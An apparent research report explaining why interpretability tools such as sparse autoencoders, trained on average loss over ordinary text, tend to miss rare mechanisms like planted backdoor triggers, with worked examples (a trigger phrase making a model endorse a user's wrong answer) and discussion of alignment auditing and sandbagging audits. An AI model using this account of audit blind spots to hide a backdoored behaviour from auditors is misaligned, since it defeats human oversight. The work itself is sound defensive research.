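# Why interpretability methods trained on average loss underweight rare but consequential mechanisms

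## Decomposing a network and the losses that train the decomposition

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by breaking the network into parts small enough for a person to inspect. One widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal signals as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A newer family of methods, parameter decomposition, splits the network's weights instead. Researchers train both by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the decomposition approximates the original, averaged over a large sample of ordinary text. This averaging is a problem for anyone using these tools to check a model for danger, because some of the parts that matter most for safety are rarely active on ordinary text.

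### Activations and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. The list at a given layer is the token's activation vector, written *a* below. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers often use as a test case, the vector has 768 numbers.

Reading a network one neuron at a time explains little, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) mentions one that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022)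 demonstrated this in small artificial networks and found that it is useful when features are rare, since rare features are seldom active at the same time and so seldom interfere. Features in real language models can be very rare. The same paper points out that models know about people with only a modest public presence, including some of its own authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

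An SAE tries to undo the overlap in two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list *h*, and the decoder uses that list to build an approximate copy, *â*:

```
h = ReLU(W a + b)
â = c + h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …
```

ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The SAE learns *W*, *b*, *c* and each *wᵢ*, which is a fixed direction with as many entries as *a*. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Each direction in it is called a latent, and a latent is active on a token when its *hᵢ* is above zero. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used a dictionary of 46,080 latents for GPT-2 small, sixty for each entry of the activation vector.

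This report uses "latent" for what many papers call a "feature". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, reserves "latent" for what the SAE has learned, to distinguish it from the concepts the model itself uses. The two can differ, since a model may use a concept for which the SAE has no latent.

Nearly all the latents are zero on any one token. At the word "Lima", for example, a latent for South American cities might be 3.1, a latent for capitals 1.4, and all the others zero. The copy is then 3.1 times the first latent's direction plus 1.4 times the second's, plus the constant *c*. The number of active latents on a token is its L0, which is 2 here. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million latents, with L0 values between 10 and 150.

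### The reconstruction loss

In the basic design, the training loss on one token is

```
‖a − â‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)
```

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. Shu and colleagues explain that an SAE trained without the penalty could reproduce its inputs without disentangling anything. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active and usually makes the copy less accurate.

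Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the *K* largest values of *h* and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty. The JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 zero every value below a learned threshold and penalise L0 directly. These designs change how many latents an SAE can use on a token, but they still use the same squared error to measure how good the copy is.

The reconstruction loss is called the mean squared error (MSE) because training minimises its mean over many tokens. With *N* tokens, each token's error has a weight of 1/*N* in that mean. The tokens come from text in roughly the proportions in which it ordinarily occurs. Braun and colleagues trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each, or about 410 million tokens, from Open Web Text, a public collection of web pages. McDougall and colleagues drew text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining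 data, then used chat conversations to adapt the SAEs to the versions of the model that follow instructions. Neither group tried to collect inputs on which a model might do something dangerous, and they had no particular reason to for a general-purpose tool.

### The KL loss

Squared error penalises a mistake in *a* by its size, whether or not later layers use the part that went wrong. Braun and colleagues argued that a feature's effect on MSE may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on what the network does, and that an SAE can use much of its limited dictionary on features that matter little. They instead evaluate the copy by the model's output.

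To compute the KL loss, the researcher runs the same model twice on the same text. In the first run, the model computes its probabilities for the next token as normal. In the second, the researcher replaces the activation vector *a* at one layer with the SAE's copy *â*, and the remaining layers use the copy to compute a second set of probabilities. The KL loss is the KL divergence between the two sets. Training adds the sparsity penalty as before and adjusts only the SAE. Because the KL loss doesn't compare *a* with *â* directly, a copy that differs greatly from the original adds nothing to it if the output probabilities are the same.

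KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions *P* and *Q* over possible next tokens,

```
KL(P, Q) = sum over tokens x of P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )
```

Suppose the only possible tokens were "Lima" and "Quito", and the text so far was "The capital of Peru is". The original model gives Lima a probability of 0.9 and Quito 0.1. With the SAE's copy in place, the model gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.365 − 0.139, which is about 0.23 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If both runs had given the same probabilities, the divergence would be zero. Swapping *P* and *Q* changes the result from 0.23 to 0.31. Papers differ on the order, with Braun and colleagues writing the substituted run first and McDougall and colleagues the original. The order changes the size of the penalty for a given mistake, but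 not how often the mistake occurs.

Few people train on KL alone. Karvonen (2025) reports in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that most SAEs still learn from squared error only. He proposed adding a KL term for just the last 25 million training tokens and rescaling it at every step so that KL and squared error carry equal weight. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs in a similar way. Braun and colleagues also tried adding reconstruction error at the later layers, because the substituted run might otherwise reach the right output by a route the original model never takes. All of these combined losses still average over the training tokens.

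### What an auditor needs from the parts

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, define alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Testers can only try the inputs they think of. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wrote that safety requires claims such as "this model will never lie", while machine learning normally deals in expected values over a distribution. He suggested that decomposing a model into a complete set of features might let an auditor check them one by one and so cover all of the model's behaviour, including behaviour that no test has produced. Elhage and colleagues had made the same case a year earlier and concluded that an account of a model must also hold off distribution, on inputs unlike the training text.

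Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and even a complete list would not be enough for an audit. Elhage and colleagues note that a model that represents the world will represent unsavoury things in it, so an auditor who finds a latent for deception still has to work out which computations use it. But the idea does depend on completeness, because a list that covers nearly everything the model does on ordinary text can still lack the part the auditor is looking for.

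Practice falls short of this. Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and gave an automated investigator various tools for finding them, and the SAE helped little on any type of model. This is weak evidence about rare mechanisms, because some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary responses, and the SAE tool reported only the latents that were most active on 50 generic prompts. Even if the dictionary contained a latent for a secret phrase, that latent would not have activated on those prompts. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise in catching models that underperform on purpose, the auditing team did not use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken significant time and effort. An auditor short of time will probably use a ready-made dictionary, and the public ones are trained on typical data.

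### A model with a trigger phrase

Backdoors are a concrete example of this difficulty. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for defences against poisoned models, defines a backdoor attack as one that implants a behaviour that activates when a trigger, a phrase of one or more tokens, is present. The attack is stealthy if the defender has trouble noticing a change in the model or eliciting the behaviour, and if only the intended trigger activates it.

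A model like the one in the opening example of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito asks for the capital, the model answers Lima. When "Quartz ledger:" precedes the same question, the model agrees that the answer is Quito. Agreeing with the user's mistake would be plainly harmful if the question were about the safe dose of a drug. An auditor of this model isn't told that a trigger exists. The phrase is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so a blind search through strings of that length would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ candidates to try.

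*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied a real example of such models, Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers deliberately trained in some harmless triggers. When "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" is added to an English prompt, the model continues in French. The Gaperon triggers work up to 99% of the time. Earlier research on the same models found that the triggers redirect language machinery the models already had, so the new part of a backdoor may be small. A mechanism is a part of the computation that does one job and is used only on some inputs. In the "Quartz ledger:" model, the mechanism at issue recognises the phrase and shifts the answer towards the user's suggestion. The ability to agree with a user may already be there, with its own latents, and an auditor who found those latents would learn nothing about the phrase.

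Suppose an SAE has no latent for that mechanism, so its copy of the activation vector loses the signal. On a prompt with the trigger, the original model might give Quito 0.99 and Lima 0.01, while the substituted run gives the reverse. The KL divergence on that token is about 4.5 nats, twenty times the figure in the earlier example. The KL loss therefore penalizes the omission heavily wherever the phrase occurs. On every other token the mechanism is idle, so leaving it out changes neither the activation vector nor the output, and dictionaries with and without the latent score the same on either loss. If the training text never contains the phrase, they score the same on the whole corpus.

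The argument for the KL loss has this same limit. Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it is "important for explaining the network's behavior on the training distribution". The trigger mechanism explains none of the network's behaviour on text without the phrase, so it is unimportant by this definition.

Both losses are averages over typical data, so the weight they give a mechanism depends on its firing rate, the fraction of training tokens on which it is active, as well as on how much the loss increases each time the decomposition misses it. Switching from reconstruction error to KL divergence changes the size of that increase but not the firing rate, so leaving out a mechanism that ordinary text almost never activates still adds almost nothing to the average loss.

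## How an average loss weights a mechanism by its firing rate

Take a decomposition that contains some mechanism, and remove that mechanism while leaving everything else as it was. Let *d*, the cost per firing, be the average rise in the loss on tokens where the mechanism fires, and let *e* be the average rise on all other tokens. If the mechanism's firing rate is *p*, then

```
rise in average loss = p · d + (1 − p) · e
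```

Removing a mechanism raises the average loss by *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *e*, where *p* is the fraction of tokens on which the mechanism fires, *d* is the average rise in loss on those tokens, and *e* is the average rise on all other tokens. If removal changes nothing on the tokens where the mechanism is idle, *e* is zero and the rise is *p* × *d*. If a mechanism fires once in ten million tokens and removing it raises the loss on each of those tokens by 10 nats, the average loss rises by one millionth of a nat.

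The derivation holds for any per-token loss, including squared error, KL divergence or a weighted mix of the two like Karvonen's. The choice of loss affects only *d*. The derivation also holds whether the parts are latents or pieces of the weights.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) derives the same expression for a whole SAE. The SAE's expected loss is the sum, over the features in the model's activations, of each feature's firing rate times the loss the SAE incurs when that feature is present. In the paper's simplest case, this loss is 1 if the SAE has no latent for the feature and λ if it has one, where λ is the sparsity penalty for using the latent. Adding the latent then lowers the average loss by *p*(1 − λ), where *p* is the feature's firing rate. The sparsity penalty is also multiplied by the firing rate,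 because it applies only when the latent is active, so weakening it would not favour rare features over common ones.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar sum to describe what a language model itself learns. It treats a model's knowledge as a list of separate skills and weights each one by the share of predictions that need it. In the paper's toy task, 500 subtasks occurred at very different rates, and networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. A model can still learn a backdoor trigger that is rare in ordinary text, because whoever plants the backdoor can train the model on text in which the trigger is common. The SAE then trains on ordinary text, so the same mechanism has a lower *p* in the SAE's average loss than it had in the model's.

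### What the identity assumes

The first assumption is that *e* is zero. A small error in this assumption hardly matters for a common mechanism, but it can matter a great deal for a very rare one. If *p* × *d* is one millionth of a nat, an average effect of one millionth of a nat on the other tokens is just as large.

A latent's effect on ordinary text can favor either keeping or removing it. Suppose an SAE has a latent for Latin phrases that also responds to "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the Gaperon trigger. Removing it would worsen the reconstruction wherever Latin appears, so training favors keeping it, but only because of the ordinary Latin. An auditor who looked at the text that most often activates the latent would see nothing unusual. Conversely, a latent that is useful only on the trigger may fire by accident on ordinary tokens and worsen the reconstruction there, in which case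 removing it lowers the loss. Removal can also free a place in a limited dictionary for something more common.

The second assumption is that costs add up, and it matters only when several mechanisms are missing at once. Under squared error, if the copy lacks two signals *u* and *v* on the same token, the loss is

```
‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2 u·v
```

If each signal alone adds 0.02 to the loss, the two together add 0.04 when their directions are at right angles, 0.08 when they coincide and nothing when they are opposite. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath assume right angles and acknowledge that real features violate this. They also say that absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a more general latent's role, violates their assumptions.

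KL divergence also has a cross term, because it is approximately quadratic when the change in the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) is small. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses this approximation, but it fails for large changes. For example, two latents might each carry enough of the signal for the model to answer "Quito", so removing either one would barely increase the loss, while removing both would increase it by several nats.

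Interactions are probably normal in real text. Michaud, Liu and colleagues compared Pythia language models of different sizes and found that the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that most predictions draw on more than one skill. So the losses from missing individual mechanisms don't sum exactly to the total loss. But this does little to increase a rare mechanism's weight, because its interactions with other missing parts occur only on tokens where it fires. Those interactions can change *d*, perhaps by a lot, but *p* still multiplies *d*.

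### Two mechanisms under two losses

In a hypothetical example, an ordinary mechanism A fires on one token in a hundred, and a trigger mechanism B fires on one in ten million. Under squared error, losing either one adds 0.02 units to the loss per firing, because the two signals are equally large. Under KL, losing A adds only 0.02 nats per firing because the model's prediction barely changes, while losing B adds 10 nats because the model gives a completely different answer.

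| | Firing rate | MSE per firing | Rise in average MSE | KL per firing | Rise in average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 nats | 2 × 10⁻⁴ nats |
| B (trigger) | 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10 nats | 1 × 10⁻⁶ nats |
| A divided by B | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 1/500 | 200 |

Under squared error, A outweighs B by a factor of 100,000, which is the ratio of their firing rates. Switching to KL makes B 500 times as important relative to A, but A still outweighs B by a factor of 200.

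B would fire about 41 times in a training set of about 410 million tokens, the size Braun and colleagues used. Those 41 tokens would contribute 410 nats to the summed KL loss, compared with 82,000 nats from the 4.1 million tokens on which A fires. In three of the trained SAEs that Braun and colleagues examined closely, substituting the copy raised the model's cross-entropy, a measure closely related to KL, by 0.125 to 0.145 nats per token. B's average contribution of one millionth of a nat per token is less than a hundred-thousandth of that increase, so a researcher could not tell from the final loss whether the SAE had learned B.

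Smaller training sets make the underweighting worse, because the loss weights a mechanism by its firing rate in the actual sample. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained their SAEs on 5 million tokens. A sample of that size would contain B 0.5 times on average, and about 60% of such samples would not contain it at all. An attacker can also choose a phrase that nobody has ever written on a web page. Then *p* is zero, and *d* has no effect, however large it is.

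In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from known features with widely varying firing rates. SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features, which gives some support for the squared-error half of the example.

### When a rare mechanism wins

B matches A when *p* × *d* is the same for both, that is, when

```
p_B / p_A = d_A / d_B
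```

Under KL the right-hand side is 0.02/10, or 1/500, so B gets the same weight as A when it fires at 1/500 of A's 1% rate, which is 2 in 100,000 tokens. Above this rate the average KL loss gives more weight to B. A behaviour that appeared on one token in 10,000 with the same KL loss per firing as B would outweigh A by a factor of five. Under squared error B would have to fire as often as A, on 1% of tokens, to get equal weight. The argument that KL helps is therefore correct for mechanisms that strongly affect the output and fire on between 2 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 tokens, but it stops holding at lower rates.

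The threshold also depends on the choice of A. An ordinary mechanism with the same effect on the loss, 0.02 nats per firing, that fired on one token in 100,000 would contribute 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats, and B would contribute five times as much. For a dictionary of limited size, B should be compared with the least valuable latent that training still keeps, which may be much less valuable than A. The factor of 200 is therefore not a general measure of how much KL underweights triggers.

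A small number of tokens with very high loss can still affect the average. Michaud, Liu and colleagues found that, on about 10 million tokens of test text, the Pythia models' loss was close to zero far more often than it was near any other value, but those tokens contributed little to the mean. Tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats) dominated it.

Delisle and Tan describe a more extreme case under squared error. Many language models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values at a few token positions, and these can cause a single direction to account for nearly all the variance in the activation vectors. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, that direction accounted for 97% of the variance at a middle layer, but only 3% when Delisle and Tan left out the first position of each passage. Their passages were at most 128 tokens long, so the first position made up at least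 one token in 128, which is uncommon but far less rare than B. The SAE had 62 latents that fired almost exclusively at the first position.

Here a high *d* clearly outweighed a low *p*. But under squared error, a mechanism has a high *d* only if it produces a large signal. Because the loss squares the signal's length, B's signal would have to be about 316 times as long as A's to make up for being 100,000 times rarer. A backdoor doesn't need a signal that large. Normalising each token's activation vector before training, as OpenAI did for its GPT-2 SAEs, also greatly reduces the advantage of a large signal.

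### How large the cost of one token can be under KL

KL divergence has no upper limit, so in principle a large enough error could make up for any nonzero firing rate, however low. In practice, the logarithm keeps the divergence small. If the original model is certain of a token and the substituted run gives that token probability *q*, the divergence is −ln *q*, or about 13.8 nats when *q* is one in a million. Each further tenfold drop in *q* adds only 2.3 nats.

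For B to match A at B's actual firing rate, each firing would have to contribute 2,000 nats. On a single token, this would require a *q* of about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹. A substitute that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens would incur only 10.8 nats, and a much higher figure would require a substitute that is confident and wrong. Even the example in which the model and its copy swapped Lima and Quito at 99% confidence came to just 4.5 nats, so 10 is a fairly generous figure for B.

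Some measurements of this kind exist for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that are thought to perform a given task. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to" with the right name. For each of a million pairs of sentences, they ran the model on one sentence, replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its output on the other, and measured the KL divergence from the full model. The mean was 5.15, the 99.99th percentile 12.25 and the maximum 14.64 (presumably in nats). The sentences with the highest divergence often involved a kiss or a necklace, which led them to suggest that some parts outside the circuit are dormant in normal contexts and become active for romantic objects.

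This is a harsher intervention than deleting one latent, because it disturbs most of the network and feeds it information from the wrong sentence. Even so, the worst result in a million was within a nat of the 13.8 above. A serious failure on one token could plausibly add 10 nats of loss, but probably not 2,000.

Researchers sometimes choose a measure that limits extreme values still further. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared language models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, partly so that extreme values would not dominate the averages. This divergence is a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The limit is sensible for summarising typical behaviour, but it would remove most of the advantage that KL has over squared error for finding a trigger.

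### When a trigger changes the whole response

The most serious objection to these numbers is that a trigger rarely changes just one token. The Gaperon trigger, for example, switches the whole continuation to French. If each appearance of the trigger counts as one firing, *d* should include the added loss on every token of the response. These losses can be summed because, as Li and Teng (2026) explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, the KL divergence between two distributions over whole sequences is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, given the text before it. If each of a response's 500 tokens added 10 nats, *d* would be 5,000 and B would have 2.5 times the weight of A. The two would have equal weight at 200 tokens.

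The sum is usually far smaller, because both runs of the model receive the same text. At the first token of the response, the original model predicts French, while the substituted run predicts English because it lacks the trigger signal. But the substituted run still has its ordinary latents for French, so once the text contains a few words of French, it predicts French too, and the two runs largely agree from then on.

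For an ideal predictor, the total divergence over a response has an exact limit. Suppose the substituted run behaves like a mixture of several hypotheses about the response and, before the response begins, gives weight *w* to the hypothesis that it will be the triggered one. The run then assigns any response at least *w* times its probability under the triggered behaviour, so the total divergence is at most ln(1/*w*). *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives this bound for one fixed continuation, where the log losses on successive tokens sum to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole continuation. If *w* is one in a million, the limit is 13.8 nats, however long the response is. That equals the loss on one very badly predicted token, and most of it would fall on the first few tokens.

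Comparisons between a language model and a fine-tuned version of it offer indirect evidence, since they also involve two similar models reading the same text. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured the KL divergence at each token between a Llama 3 model before and after training on human preferences. The divergence was high for the early tokens and fell sharply as the response went on. *Sparse but Critical* examined models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. Their divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. On average, it was highest near the start and rose slightly at the end.

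The pattern is not universal. *Sparse but Critical* also tested a model fine-tuned to imitate example answers, and its divergence stayed elevated throughout the response. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, reports a high and sustained divergence from the base model on safety-related prompts. The first exception counts against the argument because developers often plant backdoors by training on examples. However, neither exception involves an SAE or a trigger, and an elevated divergence is still far below 10 nats on every token.

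The extra loss should persist when each new token contains information that can't be predicted from the earlier text. Suppose a trigger makes a model recite a memorised key of 64 random hexadecimal digits, with one token per digit. A substituted run that lacks the key can only guess among 16 possibilities for each digit, which adds 2.77 nats, and the first 40 digits don't help it predict the 41st. The total is about 177 nats, much more than 13.8 but much less than 2,000. At B's firing rate, A would still outweigh it by a factor of 11. A rarely used body of dangerous knowledge might be more like the key than the switch to French. If the response were long and unpredictable enough, the objection would succeed.

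The training text is also not the model's own output. If a web page contains the Gaperon phrase, the text after it is whatever the page's author wrote, probably in English. The original model may keep predicting French for some time while the page continues in English, and the limit of ln(1/*w*) doesn't cover that case. How long this mismatch lasts would depend on how the backdoor was trained, and the mismatch could make *d* several times larger than the response-based estimate.

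A low total is also a poor guide to how much the missing mechanism matters. In *Sparse but Critical*, replacing a small fraction of the trained model's token choices with the base model's lowered its accuracy to the base model's level. Similarly, a trigger that changes only the number in a question about the safe dose of a drug might add 10 nats to the loss on one token and nothing afterwards, and the loss would be the same if the number were a football score.

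Li and Teng show how far the ideal limit can fail for approximate predictors such as real networks. If a predictor's KL divergence from the ideal mixture is at most η overall, its error in a situation of weight *w* can still be of order η/*w*, and they prove that this bound is tight. Their construction changes a predictor only after one rare opening, where it replaces a long run of predictions with random guesses, so the overall average barely changes. The same reasoning applies to an SAE. Because KL is never negative, *p* × *d* cannot exceed the average loss, but the average places no other limit on *d*. An average KL loss of 0.1 nats therefore does not rule out a loss of a million nats each time B fires.

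## What changes when reconstruction error is replaced by KL divergence

KL training improves on squared error for mechanisms that are often active on ordinary text. Squared error treats all errors of the same length in the activation vector as equal, though their effects on the output can differ greatly. In the model that gives Lima a probability of 0.9 and Quito 0.1, an error that raises Quito's logit by 1 relative to Lima's causes a KL divergence of about 0.06 nats, while an error of the same length along a direction that no later layer uses causes none.

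When the changes in the logits are small, the divergence has a simple form:

```
KL ≈ ½ × variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's own probabilities
```

For the Quito error this gives 0.9 × 0.1 / 2, or 0.045 nats, which is roughly right. The variance, and therefore the KL estimate, is zero if an error leaves every logit unchanged or shifts them all by the same amount. It is close to zero if the error affects only tokens to which the model gives very low probability in that context, provided the change is small enough to keep their probability low.

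### Errors of equal size

In early 2024, an experiment on GPT-2 small seemed to show that ordinary SAEs make unusually harmful errors. It replaced the activation vector with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random vector at the same distance from the original. Over two million tokens, the reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vector, depending on the layer. The whole distribution of divergences was higher, so a few bad tokens did not explain the gap. The gap also did not correlate with how common a token was, so the finding was not specific to rare inputs.

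*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that the comparison was partly unfair. Real activation vectors vary much more along some directions than others, and a random vector that ignores this tends to have little effect on the model. The paper tested a more realistic baseline, which moves the activation vector along the difference between two real activation vectors from other text. The resulting divergence was generally close to that of the SAE's copy, and nearly the same at layer 6, though results varied considerably across layers. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) says the effect disappeared, which slightly overstates those layer-by-layer results.

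SAE errors are therefore probably not especially harmful. But the corrected experiment still supports the weaker claim that errors of the same length can differ in their effects by a factor of two or more, and the argument for KL depends only on that claim.

### End-to-end training on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues call their method end-to-end training because the KL loss compares outputs at the end of the model. They trained three kinds of SAE on the activation vectors entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using the same 410 million tokens and the same dictionary size. The first kind minimized squared error, the second minimized KL, and the third minimized KL plus the squared error at all later layers. They then closely compared one SAE of each kind, chosen so that the three had similar effects on the model's cross-entropy.

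| Training loss | Active latents per token | Alive latents | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL plus later-layer squared error | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The KL-trained SAE preserved the model's predictions as well as the ordinary SAE while using 40% as many active latents. When Braun and colleagues compared SAEs with the same number of active latents, from 50 to 300, both kinds of KL-trained SAE raised the cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as the ordinary kind. KL training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but extra computation doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or training it on twice as much text made no noticeable difference. The results at layers 2 and 10 were similar, as were those on a much smaller model trained on children's stories.

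The latents were also no harder to understand. The researchers had one language model describe each latent and another predict its activations from the description. Among SAEs with similar cross-entropy, latents from the third kind scored higher than those from ordinary SAEs at layers 2 and 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. Together, these results are good evidence that SAEs trained on squared error use many latents for details that hardly affect the model's predictions on web text.

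The third kind of SAE exists because training on KL alone leaves a lot undetermined. The KL-trained SAE matched the model's output well, but it produced later-layer activations much further from the originals than the ordinary SAE did. At layer 6, excluding the first position in each passage, its reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the original vectors, against 92% for the ordinary SAE. GPT-2 rescales its activation vector before each layer processes it, so a shrunken reconstruction can still lead to a similar output. Two KL-trained SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents.

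Evidently many dictionaries can reproduce the model's output on ordinary text. An auditor has reason to worry, because the KL loss does not require those dictionaries to agree on inputs outside the training sample. Adding the later-layer error to the loss made the latents similar across seeds and brought the later activations about as close to the originals as the ordinary SAE did, while keeping most of the reduction in active latents. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the added term may also encourage the SAE to learn features that matter less to the output.

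*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) checks for the same problem in another way. It uses KL to train transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. It then tests them by replacing one layer at a time, by replacing all layers while giving each its original input, and by replacing all layers and letting errors accumulate. Transcoders that replicated each layer's computation would score about the same on all three tests.

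Lee and Heimersheim picked latents that were inactive in a passage and pushed the activation vector along those latents' directions. Of the three kinds of latents they compared, those trained on KL alone had the smallest effect on the output. The test is imperfect because it switches on latents where the model isn't using them, and they say that matching the SAEs by number of active latents may be unfair. Still, the result suggests that KL training finds an efficient combination of latents for reproducing ordinary outputs, and that the individual latents need not have especially large effects.

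They also lengthened each SAE's errors. With the KL-trained SAEs, the divergence stayed low until the error was about 50 long, then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activation vectors at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The KL-trained SAEs apparently make errors that have little effect on the model's output up to a certain size. An unusual input might produce an error large enough to affect the output more, but the experiment used only ordinary web text and so did not test this.

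### Whether fewer alive latents means fewer rare ones

According to *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), end-to-end methods define the SAE's objective by the language model's downstream behaviour. Braun and colleagues use behaviour on the training distribution, both for this objective and to define functional importance. They evaluated their SAEs on 500 passages, about half a million tokens, from the same collection of web pages.

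They also counted a latent as dead if it did not activate on any of 500,000 training tokens. The trigger mechanism B from the earlier example fires once in ten million tokens, so it would fire 0.05 times on average in that sample. A latent that detected B perfectly would therefore have a 95% chance of being counted as dead. Even a latent that fired once in 500,000 tokens on average would have a 37% chance.

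Braun and colleagues consider fewer alive latents better, other things being equal. This makes sense if the goal is a short description of what the model usually does. For an auditor, whether fewer is better depends on which latents were lost. The fall from 26,000 to 15,000 alive latents could mean that KL training dropped rare latents, or that it reduced feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one common feature among several narrower latents.

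The paper has fairly good evidence of less splitting. Split latents tend to point in similar directions, so the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The average was 0.166 higher in the ordinary SAE than in the SAE trained on KL alone, and 0.04 higher than in the third kind. They also inspected groups of latents by hand. In one group, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases like "led by", "killed by" and "stop by", while the third kind had latents that responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. In another, the ordinary SAE had 67 latents that promoted words for starting a new sentence, such as "Moreover" and "Finally", and the third kind had 3. One of the 67 activated on full stops in baking recipes, a distinction that an auditor probably doesn't need.

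But splitting does not fully explain the differences in the number of alive latents. Within each kind of SAE, the runs with fewer alive latents had more similar neighbours, the opposite of what we would expect if the count simply measured splitting. The count also depends on how the SAEs are matched. When they were matched at about 40 active latents per token, the SAE trained on KL alone had 25,000 alive latents at layer 6 and the ordinary one had 21,000, while the third kind still had the fewest, at 15,000. Raising the learning rate reduced the number of alive latents for every kind of SAE, and the third kind had much larger gradients than the others at layer 6, so part of its low count may come from the optimisation.

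None of these measurements gives the firing rates of the latents that disappeared. The researchers thought that, in one group of latents for specific words and phrases, the third kind's latents might even activate on fewer tokens than the ordinary ones. A more direct test would compare the distribution of firing rates before and after KL training. McDougall and colleagues plotted such distributions for their SAEs over about 51 million tokens, a hundred times the sample that Braun's group used to identify dead latents. B would fire only about five times even in the larger sample.

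### Lowering the KL loss without learning new latents

Later work achieved the benefits of KL training with much less compute, and showed that much of the improvement has little to do with which features the dictionary contains. Karvonen found that adding a KL term to the loss for only the last 25 million tokens closed 20% to 50% of the cross-entropy gap between the original model and the model with the SAE substituted. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, this matched or beat full end-to-end training at most sparsity levels and took about half the time. It did worse at the strictest level, 20 active latents per token.

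Karvonen then tried other ways of correcting the same SAE. Small linear adapters placed after it achieved about 60% of the improvement, but adding them to an SAE that he had already fine-tuned gave almost no further improvement. He also restricted the fine-tuning to rank-2 changes in the SAE's weights, meaning that the change to each weight matrix could use only two independent directions, and still got more than half the improvement. He concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct.

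A correction with so few degrees of freedom cannot add separate latents for thousands of rare mechanisms. It is more likely to adjust something that affects many tokens at once.

The way researchers combine the two losses further limits what KL can do for a rare mechanism. KL and squared error can differ in scale by a factor of 50 to 1,000, so Karvonen multiplies KL by the ratio of the two losses in each batch. McDougall and colleagues use the same ratio:

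```
loss = (MSE + α · β · KL) / (1 + β),   where α = MSE / KL
```

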